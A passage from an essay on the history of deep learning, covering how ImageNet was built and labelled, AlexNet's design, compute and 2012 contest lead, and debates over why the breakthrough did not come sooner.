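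PASCAL VOC already had about as many pictures per category as ImageNet. ImageNet's great advantage was its number of categories, which in the contest included 120 breeds of dog where PASCAL VOC had just "dog". Caltech-101 had fewer categories than ImageNet and fewer pictures in each. Researchers usually trained on 15 to 30 of its pictures per category, or about 3,000 in total at most, so a network with AlexNet's 60 million weights would have had 20,000 weights for every training picture and could have memorised every picture. ImageNet's contest set reduced this to 47 weights per picture, but AlexNet was still prone to overfitting.

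### A list of everything

Li arrived at Princeton in January 2007 and got an office next to Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist who had spent twenty years on WordNet (Schwarz 2025, *In the hallways of Princeton*). The psychologist George Miller had started WordNet in 1985 as a map of how words relate in the mind. It groups synonyms into concepts and arranges the concepts in a tree, so that a husky is a working dog, a working dog is a dog, and a dog is a mammal. Li took ImageNet's categories and name from WordNet.

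WordNet has about 80,000 noun concepts. Li's team hoped to illustrate most of them with 500 to 1,000 pictures each, or about 50 million in all. The psychologist Irving Biederman had estimated that an average person recognises about 30,000 kinds of object, and Li wanted a computer to learn from a similar range.

The team searched for candidate pictures on several search engines. Each query returned at most a few hundred to a thousand images, so the team varied the wording. For a whippet, they also tried "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and they translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had an average of over 10,000 candidates per category.

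Many of the candidates were wrong, so people would have to look at every picture. In a 2010 talk, *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, Li reported that on average 26% of the candidates for each type of mammal were correct. The share was 80% for the bottlenose dolphin but only 3% for the vaquita, a rare porpoise.

### Nineteen years of looking

Li's first plan was to pay students. The talk sets out the sum:

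40,000 categories × 10,000 candidates × 3 checks ÷ 2 images per second = 600 million seconds, or about 19 years.

This assumes that someone looks at pictures day and night. At 2,000 working hours a year, the job would take one person 83 years. At $10 an hour, the rate Li had in mind for undergraduates, it would cost about $1.7 million. In a later talk, *Large-Scale Visual Recognition Powered by Big Data and Big Crowd*, Li (2013) estimates 20 years and over $2 million for graduate students.

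The team then considered letting a program pick the pictures, with people only correcting its choices. They gave this up because the dataset would inherit the program's blind spots. As Li and Deng put it, machine-generated datasets "can only match the best algorithms of the time".

In the summer of 2008 a graduate student told Li about Mechanical Turk, a website that Amazon had opened in 2005, where people do small tasks for small payments. Li later told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that the decision to use it was "a consequence of desperation". ImageNet had no images in July 2008, 3 million by December and 11 million by April 2010.

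### Votes on a Burmese cat

Workers saw a definition and a page of candidate pictures, and clicked on those that matched. Some did not read the definition, which mattered for words with several meanings. In WordNet, for instance, "keyboard" can also mean a rack of hooks for keys. Li's team therefore made workers pass a short quiz first. They also mixed in pictures whose correct answers they already knew, to catch people who clicked at random.

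Even honest workers disagreed, especially about fine distinctions, so the team collected several votes per picture and varied the number by category. For each category, at least ten people voted on a small sample of pictures, and a program used their votes to calculate how much to trust any combination of answers. The 2009 paper gives part of the result for two categories.

| Votes | Probability that it is a cat | Probability that it is a Burmese cat |
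|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |

If the team had required a probability of 0.95, two yes votes would have been enough to label a picture as a cat, but even three would not have been enough for a Burmese cat. The program kept collecting votes until a picture reached the threshold. An independent group then checked 80 categories and found that 99.7% of the pictures were correctly labeled. Russakovsky and colleagues got the same figure when they checked 1,500 test images from the contest by hand and found five errors.

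By Li's 2013 count, more than 50,000 workers had looked at over 160 million images and made over 550 million yes-or-no decisions. That is about 3.4 decisions per image, and roughly one image in eleven was kept. At Li's planned rate of two images a second, the work would have taken 76,000 hours, or an average of about an hour and a half per worker.

Some retellings give larger numbers, such as the "nearly a billion" candidate images Li mentions in a TED talk transcribed by Digitalcast. The lower figure is more plausible for the images people looked at, since 10,000 candidates for each of 15,000 to 22,000 categories would make 150 to 220 million.

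The cost of this labelling is less clear. A 2008 presentation on Mechanical Turk, reproduced in Georgia Tech slides, gives a price of $5,000 for 100,000 items, apparently annotations. At that rate, five cents each, 550 million decisions would have cost $27.5 million, so Li's team must have paid far less per decision. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* classes such labelling as "ghost work", a term coined by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri for the hidden human labour behind automated services. *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* (2021), a critical history of ImageNet, likewise finds that the usual accounts hide some of this labour.

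### A poster in Miami

Few of Li's colleagues thought the project was a good idea. A mentor told her in 2007 that she had taken it "way too far", according to Understanding AI. Deng recalls people asking why anyone would try to recognise thousands of objects when programs could not yet do so reliably for one. Olga Russakovsky, who joined the project as a graduate student at Stanford, gave Schwarz a more general reason for the lack of interest: "Prestige comes from building models."

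Money was tight as well. Fei-Fei Li has said that every federal grant application for ImageNet failed. However, the 2009 paper's acknowledgments list a National Science Foundation grant to Kai Li, a senior Princeton professor who backed the project, and research grants from Google, Intel, Microsoft and Yahoo. Fei-Fei Li wrote in her memoir, as quoted by Understanding AI, that the lab spent two years "on the knife-edge of our finances".

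Li's group presented ImageNet at a computer-vision conference in Miami in 2009. The organisers gave them a poster rather than a talk, so they stood beside a printed summary of the work and waited for people to stop by.

The paper offered some evidence that more data would help, but none of it involved neural networks. In one experiment, a program identified animals by finding the most similar pictures in ImageNet, and it did much better with all the pictures in each category than with only 100. Another experiment used AdaBoost, which combines many weak rules into a stronger one.

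The popular methods of the time performed poorly on the whole collection. In 2010 Li, Deng and others tried to sort 9 million pictures into 10,000 categories, using half for training. The best method, a support vector machine, was right 6.4% of the time, which was well above the 0.01% expected from guessing but of little practical use. Training it took about six years of processor time, and even on a cluster of computers a single set of experiments took weeks.

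To attract more interest, Li's group started a yearly contest in 2010 that used a subset of ImageNet. The organisers' slides describe 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, chosen from a collection that then held 12 million. Eleven teams entered the first year. Entries using support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011.

### Speech and translation had their data earlier

The American military paid for large speech datasets long before 2012. In 1990 and 1991 Texas Instruments recorded Switchboard for DARPA, the military's research agency. It contains about 2,400 telephone conversations between strangers, with 543 speakers and about 260 hours of talk. From 2003 the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania released a larger collection called Fisher, also for a DARPA programme, with nearly 2,000 hours. Both were as deliberate as ImageNet, because somebody had to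 recruit the speakers and transcribe what they said. Researchers used them for an older kind of recogniser, which compared short slices of sound with statistical profiles of each speech sound. In 2011, twenty years after the Switchboard recordings, Microsoft researchers trained a deep network on them.

Data for machine translation needed less preparation, because governments and international organizations had already paid for the translations. Canada's parliament publishes its debates in English and French, the European Union translated its parliament's debates into all its official languages, and the United Nations issues documents in six languages. Researchers still had to match each sentence with its translation, but a program could do most of that by comparing sentence lengths.

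In the early 1990s, Peter Brown and Robert Mercer's group at IBM used nearly 1.8 million pairs of sentences from the Canadian parliamentary debates. Their method matched words across the two languages by how often they appeared in paired sentences. If "the house" is paired with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur", then "la" probably means "the", which leaves "maison" for "house". In 2005 Philipp Koehn published a collection from the European Parliament with about 30 million words in each of 11 languages. The neural translation systems that arrived in 2014 could learn from the same kind of text.

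### Who believed in data?

"Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data," Li said in the interview that Understanding AI quotes. That was broadly true of computer vision but not of language research.

In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft studied programs that choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text can serve as training data, because its author has already chosen the right word. Banko and Brill trained four simple methods, one of them a single-layer neural network, on up to a billion words, about a thousand times more than earlier work on the problem had used. Each tenfold increase in text brought a similar improvement, and all four methods were still improving at a billion words. Adding text helped much more than changing the method. Banko and Brill suggested that researchers reconsider how they divided their spending between improving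 algorithms and collecting text.

Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google made a broader case for data in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, published in 2009, the same year as ImageNet. They argued that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. They thought speech recognition and translation had advanced furthest because people transcribe and translate every day for their own purposes, which produces huge numbers of examples. They also cited a program that filled holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs. It worked poorly with thousands of pictures to choose from and well with millions.

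The Google researchers advised using data that already existed rather than hoping for labels that did not. Li's team instead paid for the labels. Much of the success the Google researchers described came from little more than counting words and phrases, so their enthusiasm for data was not an argument for neural networks.

### Could somebody have built ImageNet sooner?

WordNet had existed for years, Google's image search covered a billion pictures by 2005, and Mechanical Turk opened that November. Li's team collected its first 3 million images within about five months of finding Mechanical Turk, so someone with the same idea could probably have had a similar dataset by 2006 or 2007.

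Even without Mechanical Turk, the project was too expensive for a young professor but not for a large company, which could have hired forty people to look at pictures for two years. Li estimated the cost at $2 million, the amount Nvidia spent on research and development every 18 hours in the year to January 2012. The main obstacle was that few people thought the result would be worth having.

The idea that data was stored up during the AI winter therefore fits the photographs much better than it fits the dataset. Millions of people put pictures online whether or not AI was in fashion, but ImageNet existed because a small group took the risk of building it. In *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, Li and Krishna (2022) attribute much of the progress to researchers' pursuit of critical problems, which they call "north stars", rather than to accumulation. The neural-network winter did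 not stop the project, since its builders expected other methods to use the data, but a winter in computer vision as a whole might well have stopped it.

ImageNet also had only three years to lie idle before the contest of 2012.

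## How large was the jump at ImageNet in 2012?

Every team in the ImageNet contest had the same photographs to learn from, so the scores are a fair measure of how far AlexNet led its rivals. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, each team also received 50,000 labelled images for checking its work, then ran its program on 100,000 new images whose labels the organisers kept secret. The organisers ranked the teams by top-5 error, the share of images for which none of the program's five guesses matched the official label. Five guesses are fairer than one because a photograph often shows several things but has only one official label. Random guessing would give a top-5 error of 99.5%.

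### Eight layers

Krizhevsky scaled every photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and fed the network patches of 224 by 224. Each pixel has a red, green and blue value, so a patch contains 150,528 numbers. These pass through five convolutional layers and then three fully connected ones, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The sizes in the second column come from Krizhevsky and colleagues, and the other two columns follow from them by multiplication.

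| Layer | Filters or units | Weights | Multiply-and-add steps per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3 | 35,000 | 105 million |
| 2, convolutional | 256 filters of 5 × 5 × 48 | 307,000 | 224 million |
| 3, convolutional | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 256 | 885,000 | 150 million |
| 4, convolutional | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 664,000 | 112 million |
| 5, convolutional | 256 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 442,000 | 75 million |
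| 6, fully connected | 4,096 units | 37.7 million | 38 million |
| 7, fully connected | 4,096 units | 16.8 million | 17 million |
| 8, fully connected | 1,000 units | 4.1 million | 4 million |
| Total | | about 61 million | about 0.72 billion |

Each filter in the first layer had 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights and was applied at 55 × 55 = 3,025 positions, four pixels apart, so the layer's 96 filters needed about 105 million multiplications per image. The filters were split evenly between two graphics cards. In the second, fourth and fifth layers, each filter took input only from the previous layer's filters on the same card, so the second layer's filters were 48 deep rather than 96.

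The convolutional layers account for 92% of the arithmetic but under 4% of the weights. The fully connected layers hold nearly all the weights and create most of the risk that the network will memorise the training images, so Krizhevsky applied dropout there. The last layer produces a score for each of the 1,000 categories. To turn these scores into probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results.

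Krizhevsky trained the network on batches of 128 images, which meant about 9,400 weight adjustments per pass through the training images and 840,000 over the 90 passes. Each adjustment included 90% of the previous one, so successive adjustments in the same direction grew larger. Three times, when the error on the images set aside for checking stopped falling, he cut the step size tenfold by hand. The run took five to six days on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house, according to Hsu's history for the Computer History Museum, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (2025).

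### The sums behind the compute estimate

OpenAI estimated AlexNet's training compute at 0.0054 petaflop/s-days from the structure of the network and 0.0058 from the training time. The numbers given for the first estimate, which include 0.75 billion steps per image, multiply out to 0.0056 instead. Using the 0.72 billion steps from the table gives 0.0054, or 4.7 × 10^17 operations, so OpenAI probably rounded the step count only when writing out the calculation. Together, the two estimates imply that the cards ran at about 31% of their top speed, close to the third that OpenAI had assumed.

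Both estimates cover one training run of one network. The contest entry averaged the predictions of at least five networks, which brings the total to about 2.3 × 10^18 operations and four weeks on the same computer. Krizhevsky had also spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network. About 66 runs of five and a half days would fit in a year, so the whole project may have used dozens of times as much computing as the usual figure for a single run.

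### Two winning scores

The 2012 results that ImageNet published include two scores for the Toronto team, which called itself SuperVision.

| Team | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Toronto, with extra training images | 15.3% |
| Toronto, with the supplied images only | 16.4% |
| Tokyo | 26.2% |
| Oxford | 27.0% |
| Xerox and INRIA | 27.1% |
| Amsterdam | 29.6% |
| INRIA and Xerox, a separate entry | 34.5% |

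A single AlexNet had an error of 18.2%. Averaging the predictions of five similar networks lowered it to 16.4%. For the 15.3% entry, the team added two networks pre-trained on the full ImageNet of autumn 2011, which had about 15 million images in 22,000 categories. The 15.3% entry won, but 16.4% is the better figure for comparisons with other teams and years, and Russakovsky and colleagues use it that way.

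The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, used the standard approach of the time. Its program described small patches of each picture with hand-designed formulas, such as ones for the directions of edges. It summarised all the patches in one long list of numbers, called a Fisher vector, and a simple classifier learned to sort those lists. The Oxford and Xerox teams used similar methods and finished within a percentage point of Tokyo, while AlexNet finished almost ten points ahead of Tokyo. That gap is too large to be due to chance, since the 99.9% confidence interval for each score extends less than half a point either way. AlexNet also did better than Tokyo on nearly all of the 1,000 categories, according to a later analysis by ImageNet.

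The idea of stored-up inputs predicts a lead this large over rivals with the same images. The 2011 contest provides a rough check on whether the chips alone would have been enough. That year the Amsterdam team trained a support vector machine on a GPU and won a side contest in locating objects, with an error of 42.5%. The Toronto team got 34.2% on that task a year later, although its method for locating objects was comparatively weak.

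### Years ahead of trend

A team led by the American laboratory of the Japanese company NEC won the 2010 competition with an error rate of 28.2%, and Xerox won in 2011 with 25.8%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* examines how many years of progress at that rate the 2012 result represented.

The error fell by 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011, and another year at the same pace would have brought it to 23.4% in 2012. AlexNet's 16.4% was 7.0 points lower, which put it about three years ahead of trend (7.0 ÷ 2.4 = 2.9).

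A straight line describes an error rate poorly, because this one would reach zero around 2022. AI Impacts therefore repeats the calculation with the logarithm of the error, which assumes that the error shrinks by the same proportion every year, and finds that AlexNet was four years ahead of the trend. It also tries the reciprocal of the error, which is the number of images per mistake. That number had risen from 3.55 to 3.88 and would have reached 4.21 in 2012 if the trend had continued. AlexNet reached 6.10, which put it nearly six years ahead. All three estimates are below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a large discontinuity. Using the 15.3% score raises them to about 3.4, 4.9 and 7.1 years, still below the threshold.

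AI Impacts warns that the earlier trend is very short, with only two points, and any two points fit a line perfectly. Moving the 2011 result by one percentage point would change the trend considerably.

| Winning error in 2011 | Using the error | Using its logarithm | Using its reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.8% | 1.5 years | 2.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 25.8% (actual) | 2.9 years | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |
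| 26.8% | 6.4 years | 8.6 years | 11.8 years |

The official scores could well misstate the jump by a percentage point. Only four teams entered the main contest in 2011, against eleven the year before, and the organisers had replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories. For 2012 they replaced another 90 with breeds of dog, which are hard to tell apart. The Xerox team reported that a better training procedure had improved its results by about 2%, yet its contest error rose from 25.8% to 27.1%. A single AlexNet had an error of 17.0% on the 2010 images and 18.2% on the 2012 images. The harder test probably added at least a point to error rates, so the official scores somewhat understate the jump.

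The 2010 contest images allow a cleaner comparison because the organisers later released the correct labels. The lowest error rate was 28.2% in the contest and 25.7% in work published the following year. A single AlexNet reached 17.0%, which put it two and a half to five years ahead, depending on the scale used.

On a much larger task, AlexNet looks less exceptional. In 2010, Li, Deng and others sorted pictures into 10,000 categories and got 6.4% right with one guess per picture. By October 2012 the best published result from older methods was 21.9%, and a slightly enlarged AlexNet reached 32.6%. Older methods had gained 15.5 points in two years, so AlexNet's lead of 10.7 points equalled about a year and a half of progress at that rate. This trend also rests on two points, but it shows that older methods had not stalled everywhere.

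Three to six years is therefore a reasonable estimate for the contest, with a wide margin of error on both sides. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people tried the same task and had a median error of 19%. A practised annotator tested by Russakovsky and colleagues had an error of 5.1%. AlexNet was the first entry to beat the untrained people, but it was still far behind the practised annotator.

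### Cireşan's earlier wins

Neural networks had been winning smaller image contests for more than a year. SwissCognitive's *Interview with Jurgen Schmidhuber* (2021) lists four wins for DanNet, the Lugano group's convolutional network, which Schmidhuber names after Dan Cireşan. The contests were in reading Chinese handwriting (May 2011), reading traffic signs (August 2011), tracing nerve cells in microscope images (May 2012) and finding dividing cells in breast tissue (September 2012). Hsu puts all four in 2011. *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013), Schmidhuber's own account, counts eight contest wins for the group's networks from 2009 to 2012.

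The traffic-sign contest used more than 50,000 pictures of German road signs in 43 classes. In the organisers' final ranking, GTSRB (2011), a committee of Cireşan's networks classified 99.46% of the signs correctly, compared with 98.84% for human volunteers. Pierre Sermanet, from LeCun's group in New York, came next with 98.31%. Cireşan's error rate was less than half the human rate and about a third of Sermanet's.

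Sermanet had also used a convolutional network. GTSRB's *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)* lists the two groups at 98.98% and 98.97% in the preliminary round that January. So by early 2011, two separate groups were already at the top of an image contest with the kind of network that AlexNet would use.

The breast-tissue contest drew wider competition. The Kurzweil Library's *How bio-inspired deep learning keeps winning competitions* reports that 129 organisations from 40 countries registered, though only 14 submitted results.

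The Lugano group was also improving fast on small photographs. A year after the group set a CIFAR-10 record of 19.51% error, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reduced the error to 11.2% by averaging several networks. This 43% cut was a larger proportional improvement than AlexNet's 36% over ImageNet's 2011 winner. Krizhevsky and colleagues cite the group's work and describe their own design as somewhat similar to Cireşan's.

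Sevilla and colleagues argue that the deep-learning era began around 2010. They point out that networks as large as AlexNet, networks about as deep and networks trained on GPUs all existed before it, and that deep learning convinced speech researchers between 2009 and early 2012. They also find no sudden break in training compute at the transition, and starting the era in 2012 instead hardly changes the growth rate they measure afterwards.

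Some of their examples are weak. The MNIST record of 2010, which they call a substantial improvement, was a difference of four digits in 10,000. The traffic-sign result is much better evidence, but road signs are flat, standardised and designed to be easy to recognise. None of the earlier wins showed that a network could sort ordinary photographs into a thousand categories, and many vision researchers doubted that one could.

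### Performance and attention

Performance jumped sharply on one important test, ImageNet, in 2012, in the middle of two or three years of rapid gains on easier tests. The order of events fits the idea that the inputs had been stored up. Networks trained on GPUs first won on tests where a small dataset was enough, and they won on ImageNet after someone with the right skills spent a year on it.

Attention was slow to arrive, then grew suddenly. The New York Times mentioned Cireşan's traffic-sign victory fifteen months later, in November 2012, according to KDnuggets' *How Deep Learning Keeps Winning Competitions* (2012). Hsu writes that experienced vision researchers were not convinced when Krizhevsky presented AlexNet at a conference in Florence in October 2012, though LeCun called it a turning point. *Ten Years after ImageNet* (Chawla, Nakov and colleagues, 2022) dated the "spectacular comeback"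 of neural networks to the 2012 ImageNet contest.

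## Why did nobody combine these inputs sooner?

The fastest computers of the 1990s could have done the arithmetic needed to train AlexNet, about 4.7 × 10^17 operations for one run. According to TOP500, which ranks supercomputers, the fastest in June 1997 was ASCI Red at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, with a peak speed of 1.453 trillion operations a second. Real programs run well below peak speed. OpenAI assumes that training on ordinary processors reaches 17% of it, which for ASCI Red is 247 billion operations a second. At that rate, one run would have taken 22 days. Japan's Earth Simulator, which topped the list from June 2002, had a listed peak of 40.96 trillion operations a second and would have needed 19 hours at the same 17%.

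The Australian cluster that Aberdeen and colleagues built around 2000 was far cheaper than ASCI Red and would not have been much slower. It cost about $151,000 and trained their network at 163 billion operations a second.

The last column of the table accounts for failed attempts. Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining AlexNet, long enough for up to 66 full training runs.

| Computer | Year | Speed in training (billion operations a second) | One run | 66 runs |
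|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | 1997 | 247 | 22 days | 4 years |
| Australian cluster | 2000 | 163 | 33 days | 6 years |
| Earth Simulator | 2002 | 6,963 | 19 hours | 7 weeks |
| Krizhevsky's two graphics cards | 2012 | about 990 | 5.5 days | 1 year |

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The 17% could be too low or too high. ASCI Red reached 73% of its peak on Linpack, the standard test of solving large sets of equations, and at that speed AlexNet would have taken five days to train. But solving equations is easier to divide among processors than training is. Krizhevsky adjusted the weights after every 128 images, and ASCI Red had 7,264 processors, so most would have had no image to work on unless somebody had also found a way to divide up the network. OpenAI notes that even from 2012 to 2014 most large results used no more than eight GPUs, because few groups had the software to train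 on more.

Memory would have forced the same division. ASCI Red had 1,212 gigabytes in total, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*, enough to hold the roughly 250 gigabytes of training images. But that came to only 167 megabytes per processor, and AlexNet's weights alone take up 244. On a cluster of PCs, the network would have been an even greater obstacle. Sending 244 megabytes over a typical office network of the time, at 100 megabits a second, took about 20 seconds, and the training run required 840,000 adjustments to the weights. A clever programmer could have cut this traffic a great deal, but nobody yet had a reason to learn how.

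There was also nothing to train on. Google's image search did not open until 2001, and ImageNet appeared eight years after that.

### Gwern's trap

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, attributes the delay mainly to the cost of failed runs. Somebody with the right techniques could have produced an impressive demonstration on an existing supercomputer, and the demonstration would have justified the expense. But researchers could find those techniques only by running many failed prototypes on the same machines, and nobody would pay for that. The work had to wait until computing was so cheap that a researcher with almost no money could afford to fail repeatedly.

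Gwern adds that the wait looked sensible at the time because, when computers are slow and data is scarce, researchers get better results by building their own knowledge into a program, for example by telling it to look for edges. A method that has to learn everything from examples does worst under those conditions, even if it would do best with a thousand times more computing power and data. It therefore loses funding and students, which makes it look worse still. Gwern calls this an "epistemic trap". It ended only when a single graphics card was enough to run experiments and set records.

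Peter Norvig's first attempt at a neural network shows how a shortage of computing power could be mistaken for a flaw in the method. In an interview quoted in Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Norvig recalls hearing Hinton speak at Berkeley in about 1981 and then building a network from scratch with other graduate students. It learned a simple logical function and then something a little harder. They then gave it a real problem and let it run overnight and for another day. When it still had not settled on an answer, they gave up, with no way to tell whether the method was bad or the computer was too slow. Gwern estimates that a 2020 graphics chip could do all the computing they used in less than a thousandth of a second.

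Supercomputer owners had other uses for their machines. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to develop one artificial human when millions of inexpensive real ones were available. Physical simulations had no cheaper substitute, so AI would have to wait. Japan built the Earth Simulator to run climate models and study the solid earth, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004*. The machine drew 3,200 kilowatts, so at ten cents a kilowatt-hour the electricity for one AlexNet run would have cost about $6,000, four times what Gwern thinks Krizhevsky's whole computer cost. In 1999 the computer scientist Jim Gray joked that supercomputers should start showing intelligence any day now, since they had nearly enough power, but Gwern replies that nobody was trying.

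There were a few exceptions. IBM paid for Deep Blue because chess brought publicity, and the Australian group found $151,000 for a cluster and used it to train a network on millions of examples. The Australian case is the best test of Gwern's argument, because the group had computing power and data together twelve years before AlexNet. Its network had a single hidden layer and an error rate of 33%, and it started no revival. The network was large enough but lacked the depth and small sliding filters that later made the difference. This is the sort of failure Gwern has in mind, and few groups could afford ten attempts at that price. Experiments are still expensive. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent more on them in 2024 than on the final training runs of its models.

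The claim that trials had to be large is the weaker part of the argument. Krizhevsky tested rectified units on tiny photographs, and the MNIST digits had been available since 1998. Based on the figures Cireşan's group reported, training its 2010 digit network would have taken about 92,000 hours on one 1990s processor, or half a day on the whole ASCI Red supercomputer if the work had divided perfectly. The largest machines could therefore have produced a striking result on digits by 1998. It probably would not have changed many minds, since Simard's 2003 record did not.

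Neural networks were reading a tenth of American cheques at the time, so they did not meet the trap's condition of looking useless everywhere. But they lacked a graph of their progress. Gwern cannot remember any chart of how they improved over time when he considers what evidence should have persuaded a reasonable sceptic. Banko and Brill drew a graph for language in 2001, and somebody could have done the same on a workstation by training networks of several sizes on increasing numbers of handwritten digits. Expecting the trend to hold for photographs would still have taken a good deal of faith.

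### Would earlier inventions have helped?

Gwern also makes the bolder claim that inventing the methods sooner would have changed little. If somebody had introduced backpropagation in the 1950s, hardly any networks would have been worth training with it. Importing convolution into the field in the 1970s would have sped up progress only slightly. Gwern adds that residual connections, shortcuts that help signals get through very deep networks, appeared in the 1980s to no effect and had to be reinvented in 2015.

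Backpropagation might have been put to use somewhat sooner. LeCun's 1989 postcode reader took about 6 × 10^10 operations to train. By Moravec's figures, the computers of the 1960s ran at around 1 MIPS, so at ten instructions per operation, one of them could have done the training in about a week. A rich laboratory might therefore have had a digit reader twenty years early, but it could not have gone on to train AlexNet, which needed seven million times as much computing.

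Better methods can make up for slower chips. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy with a forty-fourth of the operations. That saving would cut ASCI Red's time in the table above from 22 days to 12 hours and the Australian cluster's from 33 days to 18 hours. It would also have let a graphics card with a forty-fourth of the GTX 580's peak speed do the job. That is 36 billion operations a second, which gaming cards passed between 2002 and 2005.

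So a complete set of modern methods, guaranteed to work, would have saved the researchers of 2002 most of a decade. Gwern would not disagree, having written that capabilities would have risen gradually from the 1980s if people had known what they were doing from the start. The dispute is over whether anyone could have known that much so early. The 44-fold efficiency gain took thousands of people seven years of experiments on cheap GPUs. Linnainmaa's thesis and Fukushima's neocognitron show that single ideas did little good when they arrived early and unproven among many bad ones, so Gwern's claim holds for individual ideas but not for the whole set of methods.

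### Lotteries and dark matter

Hooker argues that the kind of chip mattered more than its price. Her term "hardware lottery" describes an idea that wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. For decades, the available hardware suited neural networks poorly. Chip makers had little reason to design chips for them while ordinary processors were improving so fast, because a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. Several groups still built chips or machines for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s, including an analogue chip in 1991, but without a consumer market they could not pay for the next version.

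The available software also held neural networks back. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to master Lisp or Prolog, which suited logic but were clumsy for neural networks. According to Hooker, neural networks had no obvious language until Matlab in 1992 and no healthy set of tools until the 2000s.

Hooker goes too far in writing that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with multiple layers on CPUs. LeCun trained one on a workstation in 1989, and her own essay mentions a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates et al., 2013) reports training networks with a billion weights in a couple of days on three machines with GPUs, where earlier efforts had needed thousands of CPU cores. Large networks were already possible for an organisation as rich as Google, and GPUs made them cheap.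 On this reading, the hardware lottery is one reason for the high cost of failure that Gwern describes.

Andrej Karpathy, who rebuilt the 1989 postcode reader, says in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* that computing infrastructure and software have limited progress for decades. He credits AlexNet to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, and to those who built Google's image search, Mechanical Turk, GPUs and CUDA. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, he says, did the "final assembly". He calls the small improvements nobody notices the "dark matter" of progress. One reader compared this to James Watt's steam engine, which leaked until John Wilkinson found that his method of boring cannon could also make an accurate cylinder.

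Karpathy asks what could have brought AlexNet forward by ten years and cannot name any one thing. He suggests only supporting large organisations that keep improving the shared tools. That is a fair answer for 2002, but it explains less about the last few years before AlexNet, because everything on his list was in place by the end of 2006.

### Graphics cards without a revival, and speech with plenty of data

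Researchers ran neural networks on graphics cards from 2004, with little result for years. If a suitable kind of chip had been enough, the revival should have started then. The early cards were parallel, as Hooker's account requires, but a trial on a GPU became much cheaper than one on a CPU only between 2006 and 2009, and the first records followed in 2010. This timing favours Gwern's view that the cost of a trial is what matters. It also fits Karpathy's account, since CUDA was the kind of shared tool he means.

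Speech recognition helps separate the role of data from that of the other inputs, because its data came early. Researchers had hundreds of hours of transcribed telephone calls by the early 1990s, and the Australian group named speech as a field with enough examples for very large networks. Yet deep networks began to win over speech researchers only in 2009, when Hinton's group trained them on GPUs. In image recognition, usable GPUs were on sale before the labelled pictures existed. The two fields turned to deep networks within about three years of each other, although speech had had its data for well over a decade, so both had probably been held back by a lack of cheap, programmable parallel computing.

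*The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes Sutskever as saying that the missing pieces were labelled data, computing power and the conviction that combining them would work. Conviction is hard to treat as a separate input, because people acquire it from results, but it helps to explain why no large company built an ImageNet before Li's team did.

### How much sooner could it have happened?

Suppose someone in 2002 had known exactly what to build. If prices halved in two years, a cluster as fast as the Australian one would have cost about $75,000. The contest set had only 1,000 categories, so by the formula Li used for the whole of ImageNet, checking the candidate pictures would have taken about 4,200 hours, or $42,000 at $10 an hour. The total would have been less than $120,000, plus perhaps as much again for the engineering needed to keep 196 processors busy. AlexNet could therefore have come about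 ten years earlier at most, and only if someone had already known what to build.

Researchers who didn't yet know the combination would work needed experiments that took little time and money, and those depended on CUDA. A dataset like ImageNet could have been ready by 2006 or 2007. Two of Nvidia's best graphics cards of 2008 would have needed 14 days for AlexNet's arithmetic, though they had less memory, so the network would have had to be somewhat smaller. Allowing a year or more for experiments, a convincing result could have come in 2009 or 2010, two or three years before AlexNet. With a bolder sponsor and some luck, it might have come four years before.

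The revival could also have come later. Li's ImageNet project nearly ran out of money, and without it vision researchers might have doubted neural networks for another year or two, even as the networks took over speech recognition.

Nobody can narrow this down much further. Hooker concedes that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and here the hardware, methods and data all affected one another. If ImageNet had appeared in 2006, that would also have changed who entered the contest, what they learned from losing and which cards they asked Nvidia for. The end point is uncertain too, because dating the revival from Cireşan's work on handwritten digits in 2010 shortens the delay by two years.

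## How fast did deep learning take over speech, vision, translation and games?

Once a few groups had shown that large networks, big datasets and GPUs worked together, others could copy them. If the chips, data and ideas had been stored up, fields that already had their data should have switched to deep learning within a few years, and fields still missing one of these inputs should have taken longer.

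In this section, a takeover starts with the first clear win, a result well ahead of older methods on a test the field cared about, and ends when almost all the leading systems relied on deep networks. Neither point has an official date, so most of the dates given here could be off by a year.

### Speech

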